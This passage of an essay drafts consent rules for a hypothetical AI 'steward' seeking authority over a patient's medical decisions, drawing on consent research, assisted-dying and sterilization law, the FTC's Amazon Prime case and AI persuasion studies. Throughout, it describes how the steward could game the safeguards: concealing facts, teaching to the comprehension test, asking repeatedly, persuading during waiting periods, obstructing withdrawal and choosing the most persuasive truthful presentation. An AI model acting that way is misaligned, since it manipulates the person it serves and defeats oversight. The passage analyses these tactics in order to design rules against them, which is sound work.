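Taylor rejects the usual explanation of why ignorance matters, which is that people who act on false beliefs are less autonomous. In one version of Dougherty's example, Candace hides the history of the skis from Courtney, and in the other neither woman knows it. According to Taylor, Courtney loses autonomy only in the first version, because Candace controls her decision by deceiving her. Nobody controls it in the second, even though Courtney's state of mind is the same. Taylor thinks consent demands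 more knowledge than autonomy does, so a person can direct her own decision and still fail to consent to what happens.

If Taylor is right, a steward that conceals a deal-breaker wrongs Ana in two ways, by taking control of her decision and by depriving her of the knowledge that consent requires. Concealment is also wrong on the fair-chance view, since nobody has a fair chance to learn what the steward has hidden. But the forty pages might well be acceptable on that view, because Ana could have read them.

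A researcher with twenty minutes per patient may only be able to offer a fair chance to understand. The steward can explain its proposal for weeks, in whatever way suits Ana, and find out what she has missed. There is no emergency, and if the steward never gets the authority, Ana keeps making her own decisions. The drafter should therefore require Ana to understand the proposal before her yes counts. Her refusal should count without a test, or the steward could respond to each no by questioning whether she understood what she was refusing.

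### Quizzes, teach-back and interviews

A quiz is easy to give and score, but it often doesn't show whether the person understands. Tam and colleagues found that people did worse on several topics, including the purpose of the trial, when they had to answer in their own words. Multiple-choice questions may let people recognize an answer they couldn't have produced. A quiz that lets people consult the form tests whether they can search a document. In one study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, patients looked up the answers as they went along, and between 34.5% and 96.6% answered correctly about the benefits of the trial, depending on whether they found the right passage.

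In teach-back, the patient explains the plan in her own words, and the clinician corrects any mistakes and asks her to explain again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a meta-analysis in which interactive methods appeared to work best, particularly those with feedback or teach-back. But doctors seldom use it. In a 2021 survey of American hospital doctors in training, only 17% said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

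A structured capacity interview goes further. An assessor asks set questions to find out whether the patient understands the facts, believes they apply to her, can compare her options and can state a choice. Suppose Ana correctly says that the steward's authority would be permanent, but privately assumes the steward would give it up if she were unhappy. She would pass a quiz and perhaps teach-back, but an interviewer would discover the mistake by asking what she would do if she changed her mind.

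If the test reveals a mistake, somebody has to explain the point again. In *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013) collected 54 methods from randomized trials, including videos, rewritten forms, longer conversations and quizzes with feedback. Tam and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which better forms and longer conversations helped, but multimedia didn't. Translation can help too. In a simulated consultation described in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, 60.0% of people with limited English understood from a bilingual form that a cancer treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 34.8% from an English form.

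Explaining again often isn't enough, though. In three of the formats that Ma and colleagues tested, parents who failed the quiz learned which answers were wrong, reviewed the material and tried again. Two thirds of the 113 parents improved their scores, but only 29 passed. Most of the others would presumably have needed several more attempts, so if a rule requires understanding, some people won't meet it and the steward will have to do without their consent.

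### Language models as explainers

A language model can explain something as many times as a patient wants. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (2025) argues that models could give explanations at any hour in the patient's preferred language, and adjust them as she asks questions while keeping the core information the same for everyone.

There is still little evidence that using a language model in the consent process improves patients' understanding. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, but 28 assessed what the models wrote rather than how people fared in a consent process that used one. In a randomized trial, patients who could ask GPT-3 about an X-ray examination of their heart arteries understood its risks better than those who relied on a physician. In another, some men considering a vasectomy talked to GPT-4 before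 their appointment. Doctors rated these men's understanding at 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the other men, and their consultations were about three minutes shorter. These ratings were the doctors' impressions, not results from a comprehension test. A 2025 trial found that ChatGPT left patients awaiting knee replacements less anxious and more satisfied, but the review reports no result on their understanding.

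*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. Models usually made surgical consent forms easier to read, but none of the studies of these forms showed that patients understood more. In a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower after a model shortened the sentences. Current systems might explain much better than GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but they might also be much better at making an incomplete explanation feel complete.

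Researchers have also let one model write both the explanation and the test. Waters (2025), in *AI meets informed consent*, describes how GPT-4 summarized consent forms for cancer trials and wrote multiple-choice questions to check whether patients understood. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports on a study of this kind in which more than 80% of participants said they understood better. The model's questions and answers mostly agreed with human annotations, but it made errors when it went beyond the source text. This arrangement may work well enough when the model has no interest in what the person decides, but the steward does, and it can leave the same risk out of both the explanation and the test.

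### How the steward can get Ana through the check

The steward could start by choosing which facts to tell Ana. It tells her that she missed 31 doses last year and that it would have prevented every one. It adds that she may ask it to explain any decision, and that stewards make fewer prescribing errors than doctors do. All of this is true, but the steward doesn't mention that stewards tend to stop cancer treatment earlier than patients who decide for themselves. Ana's mother continued treatment to the end, and the steward knows that Ana would want to do the same. It would tell her if she asked, but it has given her no reason to ask.

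The steward could also teach to the test. Suppose 40 facts matter to Ana's decision, and the check has ten questions, each about a different fact, with a pass mark of eight. If the steward knows which facts the questions cover, it can teach her only eight of them, and she will pass while knowing 20% of what matters.

This takes more than pointing out the answers. Ma and colleagues tested one format that highlighted every passage the parents needed for the quiz, and 19.1% passed, barely more than with plain text. But the steward talks to Ana most days and could rehearse the eight facts with her until she had memorized them.

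An obvious repair is for somebody else to draw ten questions at random from all 40 facts once the steward has finished explaining. On average, the draw will include only

10 × 8/40 = 2

of the facts Ana knows. To pass without guessing, she would need it to include all eight. There are 847,660,528 ways to choose ten facts from 40, and only 496 of them include those eight, so her chance of passing is about 1 in 1.7 million.

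If every question has four possible answers and she guesses, she will get four right on average, and her chance of passing rises to about 0.9%. If the steward could test her every day with a new draw, she would have an even chance of passing within about 75 days. Open questions would prevent most lucky guesses, and the rule will need a limit on repeated attempts anyway.

Some people who know a lot will also fail when the questions are drawn at random. If Ana knew 32 of the 40 facts and didn't guess, she would average eight right answers but pass only about 69% of the time. That seems acceptable, since somebody can explain what she missed and test her again with new questions.

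Counting all facts equally is a bigger mistake. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, most of the parents who missed the hardest question and retook the quiz missed that question again, but they could still pass by answering the other five correctly. The check needs some questions that Ana has to get right. If she doesn't know that the steward's authority would be permanent, she shouldn't be able to make up for it with right answers about drug doses.

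The steward can predict those compulsory questions and drill Ana on the wording, so the examiner should ask what would happen in situations she hasn't rehearsed. For example, who decides if a surgeon offers her an operation in three years' time and she wants it, but the steward advises against it? Such questions also test whether she understands how the permissions combine. She could accurately describe each of the ten small permissions from earlier and not realize that two of them together let the steward act because she hadn't answered.

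### What the check leaves open

A random draw only helps if the list is complete. Suppose five more facts matter and only the steward knows them, such as how often it has misjudged patients like Ana. No one else can add them to the list, so she could score full marks without hearing any of them. Most writers accept that a patient can consent to a drug with side effects nobody has discovered, but Ana's position is different if the steward knows these facts and withholds them. The rule can require the steward to tell a reviewer anything it expects would change her answer. A dishonest steward might disobey, but her consent would then be void if anyone found out.

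Other facts may be beyond any human. The steward might choose a treatment because of patterns in millions of patient records that no doctor could follow. Ana could do as Keren and Lev suggest and accept the treatment, knowing that she doesn't understand why it should work. This seems reasonable for a single treatment, especially if she can stop it. But she can understand who will decide, for how long, and whether she can get the decision back without following the steward's medical reasoning. Those facts are simple enough for almost anyone, so the drafter can let Ana consent while admitting that she doesn't understand the medicine, as long as she understands the transfer of control.

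She also can't know in advance what it will be like to live without making these decisions. The encyclopedia mentions experiences that people can't fully understand beforehand because the experiences change their values so much. Giving up control of her care might be one. Other patients could tell her how it affected them, but they couldn't predict its effect on her.

Telling Ana that the steward's friendly manner affects her may not protect her from its influence either. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, argue that social robots can trigger social instincts so deep-rooted that people may be unable to decide meaningfully, however well informed they are. They think physical robots do this more strongly than characters on a screen, so the argument may apply less to the steward if it has no body.

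The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs and adds:

*An independent reviewer lists the facts that matter to the decision, with help from someone who opposes the proposal. The list covers what a reasonable person would want to know and what Ana in particular would want to know. The steward must tell the reviewer anything it expects would change her answer, and a yes is void if it held such a fact back. When the steward has finished explaining, an examiner whom it did not choose asks Ana to say in her own words what she would give up, for how long, and whether she could get it back. She must get all of this right. The examiner then asks her open questions drawn at random from the whole list. She may agree without understanding a medical point if she knows that she doesn't understand it. If she fails, someone may explain again and test her with new questions, but until she passes she has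 not consented. She never has to pass a test to refuse.*

The examiner should repeat the check with new questions on the fourteenth day, because Tam and colleagues found that people tested later were less likely to be able to name a risk. But Ana could pass both checks and still have agreed only because the steward asked her on the days of the frightening results.

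## Set waiting periods, limits on repeated requests and a right to withdraw

Under the original rule, Ana must repeat her consent after 14 days, and the steward got round this by timing her next test. It could also have got round the rule by asking often, because the rule has no provision for refusals. Ana could say yes on the 3rd of the month, no on each of the next sixteen days and yes again on the 20th, and the steward would have two yeses more than 14 days apart. The rule also has no provision for Ana changing her mind after the second yes.

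### What a delay is for and what it costs

A waiting period gives fear, pain or excitement time to pass. Ana can also use it to talk to her sister or to a doctor who has no stake in the outcome. If she still wants the same thing at the end, that is some evidence that her wish is settled. These purposes may need waits of very different lengths. The shock of a test result might fade overnight, but it might take a month to get an appointment with an independent doctor.

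A waiting period also delays a decision that the person may have every right to make, even if she made up her mind years ago. If she is dying, pregnant or losing the capacity to consent, the delay can take the choice away.

Oregon's assisted dying law combines repeated requests with waiting periods. *Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*, as published by the Oregon Health Authority, requires a terminally ill adult who wants lethal medication to make a spoken request, a written request, and a second spoken request at least 15 days after the first. The doctor can't write the prescription until 15 days after the first spoken request and 48 hours after the written one. Since a 2019 amendment, patients don't have to complete a waiting period if their doctor expects them to die before it ends. Without that exemption, a delay meant to prevent hasty choices would stop these patients from choosing at all.

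Canada went further in 2021, when Parliament dropped the ten-day wait between request and assisted death for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable. For everyone else, it introduced a minimum of 90 days for assessing the request.

Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, requires a longer wait for sterilization than Oregon does for a lethal prescription. It pays for the operation only if between 30 and 180 days have passed since the patient consented (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The federal government adopted these limits in the 1970s, after doctors had sterilized many poor women without meaningful consent. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Provider Guide* (2026), the wait can shrink to 72 hours if the baby arrives early or the patient needs emergency abdominal surgery. Nobody may obtain consent from a patient who is in labour, is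 seeking or having an abortion, or is affected by alcohol or other drugs.

Suppose a woman decides on sterilization three weeks before her baby is due. If she gives birth on time, Medicaid won't pay for the operation during the same hospital stay, and she has to come back for it with a newborn at home. If she had signed the consent form seven months earlier, it would have expired. Patients whose operations aren't publicly funded don't face this federal waiting period, so the rule now delays mainly the poor women it was written to protect. *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) proposes changing the waiting period, keeping the form valid for 365 days and dropping the ban on consenting around an abortion.

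The paperwork also no longer fully serves its purpose. Under the Oregon Health Authority's list of errors, a clinic can correct a missing patient signature and resubmit the form, but not a missing signature from the staff member who obtained the consent. It also can't correct a form signed 29 days before the operation, however certain the patient was.

Cooling-off rights instead let the agreement take effect at once and give the person a period in which to undo it. European Union law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, and a US federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales. This avoids delaying people who are sure, but a buyer who has made a mistake must notice it and act before the deadline, and a persuasive seller only has to keep her content until then. A cooling-off right would suit Ana badly, because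 the steward would already be running her care while she was supposed to be reconsidering.

A wait before the transfer burdens Ana much less than it burdens Oregon's patients or the pregnant woman, because she goes on making her own decisions until it ends. The hard case is when she has an operation in five days and would like the steward to be in charge while she is unconscious. An exemption for urgent cases would be easy to abuse, since the steward could wait until the week before an operation to raise the subject. The drafter doesn't need an exemption, because the rule already lets the steward advise whoever decides for Ana when she can't.

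### How the steward can use up the delay

The fourteen-day wait helps Ana only if something other than the steward influences her during it. The steward talks to her most days. After her first yes, it can remind her how relieved she felt, answer her sister's objections before her sister raises them, and mention the agreed date as though the decision were final. When the second request comes, she is no calmer or better advised than before, and she has had two more weeks of persuasion.

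Forbidding the steward to discuss the proposal during the wait may not be enough. It would still have to talk to her about her health, and it could make its case through its tone, for example by reporting every missed dose with a little more concern than usual. A stricter rule would have somebody else handle her medical messages for the two weeks, which would also show her what life without the steward is like. This is inconvenient, but if she can't manage without the steward for that long, it already has much of the authority it is asking for.

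Silence during the waiting period doesn't help if the steward has already persuaded her. The period starts with the first request, and the steward decides when to make it. It could spend a year praising other people's stewards, letting her struggle with forms it could have filled in, and sighing over her mistakes, without proposing anything. By the time it asked, she would firmly want to agree, and waiting another 14 days would only show that the persuasion had lasted.

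So a stable answer is evidence that Ana isn't acting on a passing mood, but it is poor evidence of where the wish came from. A longer delay doesn't help with this. If the steward's influence wears off slowly, a year's wait might be no better than a fortnight's, and if the steward keeps talking to her, a longer wait gives it more time to influence her. People can also change their minds without being manipulated. About 30% of the patients in the review mentioned earlier changed their preferences about end-of-life care, and there is no reason to think that somebody had manipulated them all.

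Oregon's law requires the patient to raise her wish to die both times, which is a better safeguard than the 15-day wait between requests. If she doesn't bring it up again herself, nothing happens. Ana's rule lets the steward ask both times, so a tired or distracted Ana need only say yes. It would be safer for her first yes to lapse unless she contacts the examiner who runs her comprehension check. The steward might still prompt her to do so, but a reviewer could find a prompt in the record more easily than a change of tone.

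Oregon also requires two people to witness the written request and attest that the patient appears capable and is acting voluntarily. At least one must not be a relative, an heir or someone who works where she is being treated, and her doctor can't be a witness. Using coercion or undue influence to get a patient to make the request is a serious felony. But the witnesses can only report what they see, and they would see no sign of a year of quiet persuasion.

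### Asking until she says yes

Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of saying yes each time the steward asks, independently of her earlier answers. If one yes is enough and a no settles nothing, her chance of having agreed at least once after *n* requests is

1 − 0.9^*n*.

If a person has a 10% chance of agreeing each time she is asked, regardless of her earlier answers, we would expect her to refuse a single request. But the chance that she agrees at least once is over half after seven requests and about 88% after 20.

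How much requiring a second yes helps depends on whether the two answers are related. People tend to stand by what they have said, so the table compares two assumptions about the second answer. If she refuses at either stage, the attempt ends and the steward starts again.

| Attempts | One yes is enough | She must confirm, and again has a 10% chance of saying yes | She must confirm, and has an 80% chance of standing by her yes |
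|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 57% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 81% |

If she tends to stand by her first answer, the confirmation hardly slows the steward down. Even if her answers are unrelated, the present wording protects her less than the table's figures for a 10% confirmation suggest, because it doesn't say that a refusal ends the attempt. A steward that asks every day for 30 days needs only two yeses at least 14 days apart, whatever she says on the other days. With a 10% chance of yes each day, the probability that it gets them is

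0.01 × (1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9² + … + 16 × 0.9¹⁵) ≈ 52%.

(Each term counts the ways to place her first and last yes a given number of days apart, with only refusals before the first and after the last.) So even though she refuses nine times in ten, the steward would more likely than not have consent that satisfied the rule within a month.

Real refusals aren't independent, so repeated requests can be harmless, or more harmful than if they were. A 10% chance might only express an outsider's uncertainty about Ana. If one person in ten like her always agrees and the other nine never do, 20 requests produce no more consent than one. Repetition exploits people whose answers vary from day to day, and the steward knows whether Ana is one of them. It also learns from each refusal. If what it learned each time raised her chance of agreeing by one percentage point, from 10% at the first request to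 29% at the twentieth, the probability that she would agree at some point would be about 99%. She might also give in just to stop the questions.

The remedy is to make refusals last. If the steward may ask only once a year, it needs 20 years to make 20 requests. A year is arbitrary, but changing it to eight months would matter far less than changing it to a day. The limit also has to cover disguised requests. The steward could change one detail and call the proposal new, ask her sister to suggest it, or ask each morning whether she has had any more thoughts. An independent reviewer should decide whether a new proposal is really the old one, as with the small permissions earlier.

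The limit applies only to the steward's requests for authority over Ana's decisions. If the steward believes she is making a mistake, it can still raise the matter again, as doctors often should when a patient has turned down a treatment, particularly if the patient misunderstood something. A doctor who raises chemotherapy again is asking about one treatment, and the patient will still make the next decision herself.

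After Ana says no, the steward can't ask again for a year, but she can reopen the question herself the next morning, so she loses only some unwanted conversations. One could also object that the rule favours refusal, because she can take back a yes at any time. The two answers are treated differently because she still has the power to agree after refusing by mistake, but gives that power away if she agrees by mistake.

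### When a right to withdraw is empty

So far, the steward has sought permanent authority. That permanence makes every other mistake more harmful, and it conflicts with how consent works elsewhere in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an intervention on a capable adult normally becomes impermissible once she changes her mind, even if she had consented to it repeatedly. The rule should therefore let Ana withdraw her consent, but the steward has several ways to make that right worthless.

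Amazon's subscription service, Prime, is a well-documented example of obstruction. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company in 2023. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes the cancellation process that Amazon used from 2016 until about April 2023 and named "Iliad", after Homer's epic of a long war. Joining took one or two clicks. To leave, a subscriber had to open a menu on Amazon's site, find the eleventh link in its third column, and then choose "End Membership" from another menu. This opened the first of three further pages instead of ending the membership.

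That page invited her to look back on her "journey with Prime" and linked to films, music and the day's deals. Following any of these links took her out of the cancellation process. The next page offered her cheaper ways to pay. The last page had five options. The first four were to be reminded later, keep the membership, pause it, or let it run to the end of the billing period. Only the fifth, at the bottom, cancelled it immediately. Cancelling took at least six clicks on four pages containing fifteen options. Someone who had joined through a television couldn't cancel on it. Customers could phone, but the FTC alleged that Amazon told its staff to send callers back to the online process, although the staff could have cancelled for them.

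The agency's original *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) uses the term "obstruction" for adding unnecessary steps to a process to dissuade people from completing it. The agency also objected to the warning icons Amazon put beside the options to cancel, because they made people afraid of losing something.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to internal documents obtained by Insider. Other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop, and some subscribers may have welcomed the reminder or the discount. But even a modest obstacle can have a large effect when millions of people face it.

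A judge ruled before the trial that Amazon had collected billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* reports that he left a jury to decide whether cancelling was "simple", as the law requires. The parties settled in September 2025, before a jury had decided. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people.

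Under the settlement, people must be able to cancel by the same method they used to sign up, and the process can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The privacy group EPIC complains in *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices* that the order requires a "simple mechanism" without clearly defining one. The United States still has no general rule on cancellation. Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that a court struck down the FTC's 2024 rule on procedural grounds in 2025, and that the agency began a new attempt in March 2026.

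European data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Websites with cookie banners have often fallen short of this. A visitor can accept every tracker with one bright button on the first screen, but has to open a settings page to refuse and find the banner again to withdraw later.

Even the European standard isn't enough for Ana if the steward reads it literally. She has to pass a comprehension check, wait 14 days and confirm before she can give it authority. If withdrawing only had to be as easy as agreeing, the steward could require the same three steps before it gave the authority back, and defend each as a protection for her. Amazon's pages also gave subscribers information before an important decision, and most of it was presumably true. The steward could likewise show Ana every dose it had saved her from missing, offer to consult her more often, and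 suggest a pause instead of withdrawal.

The drafter should therefore make withdrawing at least as easy as consenting, and leave out the safeguards that apply to consent. Under Oregon's law, a patient can take back her request for lethal medication at any time and in any manner, "without regard to his or her mental state", while a doctor who suspects that a disorder is impairing her judgment must refer her for counselling before she can get the prescription. The law, as published by the Oregon Health Authority, also makes it a felony to hide or destroy a withdrawal with the intent or effect of causing the patient's death. Ana needs a similar protection because the steward receives her messages. If she says, "I'm sick of you running everything," it could record a complaint about its manner rather than a withdrawal. She should be able to tell any doctor or nurse instead, and an ambiguous remark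 should count as a withdrawal until somebody other than the steward has asked her what she meant.

### Being asked, losing the skill and acts that can't be undone

Even a single button may be too hard to use if nobody reminds Ana that it exists. Imagine a steward that asks for authority once a month whenever it lacks it, with the same 10% chance of a yes. Let *q* be the chance that Ana takes the authority back in any month when the steward has it. Over many months, handovers in each direction balance out, so the steward has authority for a share of the time equal to

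0.1 / (0.1 + *q*).

If somebody asked her every month whether the arrangement should continue, and she gave the answers she gives now, *q* would be 0.9 and the steward would have authority 10% of the time. If nobody asks and she thinks of it herself only one month in a hundred, *q* is 0.01 and the steward has authority 91% of the time. Her opinion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from who has to raise the question.

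An authority that expires removes this advantage, because doing nothing then returns control to Ana. But renewal can also become a formality. Most parents in the study by Ma and colleagues agreed to a privacy policy even after failing a quiz on it, and Ana would soon approve a monthly form in the same way. A yearly renewal through the full procedure seems more likely to get her attention. If the authority expires while she is unconscious, the person who decides for her takes over, as the rule already provides.

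Dependence is harder to deal with. After three years, Ana's doctors write to the steward, her prescriptions arrive without her ordering them, and she couldn't name half of what she takes. She can withdraw just by saying so, but she knows she would then be in charge of treatment she doesn't understand. The steward hasn't obstructed her. It may even have done its job very well, which would have left her with less practice at managing her own treatment.

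The rule can reduce this problem by requiring the steward to keep an up-to-date summary of her treatment that another doctor could work from, and to send it as soon as she withdraws. She should also keep a human doctor who knows her. Neither measure will give her back three years of practice, so the examiner should discuss this loss with her before she agrees.

Withdrawing consent also can't undo an operation, so a patient who consents to sterilization can withdraw only until the surgeon begins. Oregon's law on assisted dying requires the doctor to offer the patient a chance to take back her request before writing the prescription. The steward should likewise offer Ana a chance to withdraw before any act that she couldn't reverse, including ending a treatment that she couldn't resume. She would still be free of routine decisions and could tell the steward to go ahead with the gravest ones,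 though having to consult her about those may seem to defeat the purpose of handing them over.

Stopping abruptly might also harm Ana if she withdraws halfway through a course of a drug that has to be tapered. The steward could exploit this by always keeping some intervention under way. It is safer if the steward's authority ends as soon as she withdraws and a doctor tells her how to taper off the drug, so that she decides about the remaining doses.

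### Promises that bind a later self

Ana might want less freedom to withdraw. She panics when test results are bad, and she fears that she would then dismiss the steward and abandon a treatment that was working. So on a calm day she tells it to ignore her if she tries to dismiss it in a panic. Philosophers call this kind of advance commitment a Ulysses contract, after the hero of the *Odyssey*, who makes his crew tie him to the mast and disregard his orders while he can hear the Sirens. Some psychiatric patients write similar instructions, asking doctors to treat them in a future episode even if they object at the time.

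There is a serious argument for letting her do this. If fear makes Ana's consent unreliable, it presumably makes her withdrawal unreliable too, and discounting one while obeying the other seems arbitrary. The instruction is also her own decision about her own body, and refusing it would stop her from deciding what happens next month, even though she may decide what happens today.

The argument is strongest when the later self lacks capacity. A patient in a severe psychiatric episode may be unable to weigh the decision, so her earlier instructions stand in for a judgment she can't make. Ana still has capacity when she is frightened, because she understands what she is refusing and why. She may be wiser when calm, but it is her frightened self who will undergo the treatment. Calling her fear a disturbance of her real will repeats the reasoning the steward used when it tried to dismiss her refusal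 of an injection.

Ulysses also had advantages that Ana lacks. He knew in advance when the danger would begin and end, his crew gained nothing by keeping him tied up, and they released him once the ship had passed. The steward would decide for itself when Ana was panicking, and it would keep its authority each time it decided that she was. She would also be frightened if she withdrew because she had discovered something alarming about the steward, and it could treat that fear as panic.

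Oregon's law makes such promises unenforceable by invalidating any term in a contract or will that would affect whether a person may withdraw her request. Oregon's case is easier because a patient who changes her mind stays alive for the time being, whereas Ana could be harmed by dismissing the steward. But she can reverse a mistaken dismissal by repeating the procedure, and a doctor can manage her treatment in the meantime. If her promise were binding, she might have no way to get out of it.

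Ana can get most of what she wants from a weaker commitment. She could ask someone she trusts to call her when she withdraws and read out what she wrote on the calm day. The withdrawal would still take effect, and she could hang up. She can also leave instructions for whoever will decide for her if she loses capacity, and a doctor should judge whether she has. She may also commit herself in the other direction by telling the steward never to ask again. That instruction can safely be permanent because she can still raise the matter herself.

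The amended rule keeps its earlier paragraphs, except that the authority is no longer permanent and the second yes must now come about as described here:

*The steward may ask Ana for this authority once a year at most, and never again if she tells it not to. It may not hint, ask through others or present the same proposal in a new form. After a first yes, it does not discuss the proposal with her, and someone else handles her medical messages for at least 14 days. The yes then lapses unless she tells the examiner, without a reminder from the steward, that she still agrees. Any refusal cancels every earlier yes. She may reopen the question with the examiner whenever she likes.*

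*The authority ends after a year unless she renews it through the whole procedure. She may end it sooner at any time, in any words, by telling the steward or anyone who treats her. She needs no reason, test or waiting period, and no earlier promise can prevent her. The steward must then stop deciding at once and send a usable summary of her treatment to her and her doctor. Before any act that cannot be undone, it must offer her the chance to stop it.*

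These paragraphs limit how often the steward can ask and how long Ana's consent can last. But they leave the steward almost entirely free to choose what she sees and hears in the conversation where it makes its one request of the year.

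## Limit how the AI may shape the answer when it asks

The steward has to choose when to ask Ana, what order to present the facts in and what tone to use. The rule so far requires it to tell the truth, cover every fact on the reviewer's list and ask no more than once a year. Thousands of different conversations would meet those requirements, and the steward can predict Ana's answer to each one.

### Choosing among honest ways to ask

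Call a complete plan for the conversation a presentation. It settles which fact comes first, what the steward compares with what, when it speaks and how. Let *P* be the set of presentations that the rule permits, and let Pr(yes | *p*) be the chance that Ana agrees if the steward uses presentation *p*. A steward that wants her agreement uses

arg max Pr(yes | *p*), over all *p* in *P*,

which means the permitted presentation with the highest chance of a yes.

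The steward breaks no rule at any step. Every presentation in *P* is permitted, and nothing forbids the steward from considering how Ana will react. A reviewer of the transcript will find a truthful, complete and polite request. The transcript doesn't show the selection because the steward made it before the conversation began.

An invented example shows how much selection could achieve. Suppose Ana has a 20% chance of agreeing if nobody arranges the request to influence her, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that each choice the steward makes in its own favour multiplies those odds by 1.5.

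| Choice | What the steward does | Chance of a yes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Opens with the doses she missed and puts the loss of control in the middle | 27% |
| Comparison | Compares its record with hers rather than with a good doctor's | 36% |
| Timing | Asks on an evening after she has spent three hours on the phone to a pharmacy | 46% |
| Messenger | Speaks in the voice it used while she was recovering from pneumonia | 56% |
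| Default | Hands her a form with "yes" already ticked, which she is free to change | 65% |

After five choices her odds are 0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.90, a chance of about 65%. Three more favourable choices, perhaps about length, pictures and the wording of percentages, would raise it to about 86%. An opponent of the proposal could lower it to about 3% by making the first five choices the other way, though Ana would hear the same facts in each case.

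A doctor has to make these choices too, since every request has some order and comes at some time. But she usually doesn't know which way each choice will sway a particular patient. If she made all five without regard to the answer, so that each was as likely to lower the odds of a yes as to raise them, the chance of a yes would average about 23%, close to where it started.

The calculation assumes that the choices work independently, but their effects probably overlap. The choices also matter less to someone with a settled view. If Ana starts with a 1% chance of agreeing, five favourable choices raise it only to about 7%.

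### What experiments have found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a mechanism much like this one. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults chatted with language models that tried to change their minds about political issues. For some conversations, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the person's opinion. The chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted shift.

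With open models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. With commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies were so alike. These gains are much smaller than those in the invented example. But all the drafts followed the same general strategy, and the researchers think selecting across strategies would probably work better. The second model also had no control over the day, the messenger or the default.

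The evidence on tailoring arguments to the individual is mixed. In the same experiments, giving the system information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for her opinion added 0.43 points on average. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found that tailoring mattered more in online debates. GPT-4 did better than human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was debating, but its lead was not statistically significant without that information. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), changing a chatbot's emotional language in conversations about charity changed people's trust in it but did not consistently change what they gave.

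*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that researchers should ask which uses of personal information work best, rather than whether personalization helps, because someone with personal information can do everything that someone without it can do, and more. By the same reasoning, knowing Ana better can't lower the steward's best possible chance of getting a yes, and the steward knows far more about her than the few details these models had.

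AI systems can also out-persuade skilled people. In three experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a UK policy by text with either an AI or a person. The AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, raised it by 8.3 points, and randomly recruited members of the public raised it by 4.7. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

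The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and people could hardly tell them apart.

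So a rule against lying may make a persuasive AI only slightly less persuasive, because it can always produce additional accurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

These studies measured opinions and small gifts. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a real, though minor, choice by letting 2,012 regular readers pick an eBook to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. They marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

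| How readers found a book | Share who chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| The same, without labels and told to hide its aim | 40.7% |

The persuasive chatbot changed the odds about as much as four of the steward's favourable choices would. Only 22.3% of its users reported noticing any steering. Chatbot users were also about as willing as search users to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Ana's satisfaction with her decision would therefore be poor evidence that the steward hadn't steered her into it.

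In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed imagined financial and emotional problems with an AI. For the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the AI had a hidden aim, compared with 12.8% when it tried to help them. Most people who talked to the manipulative systems still called them helpful.

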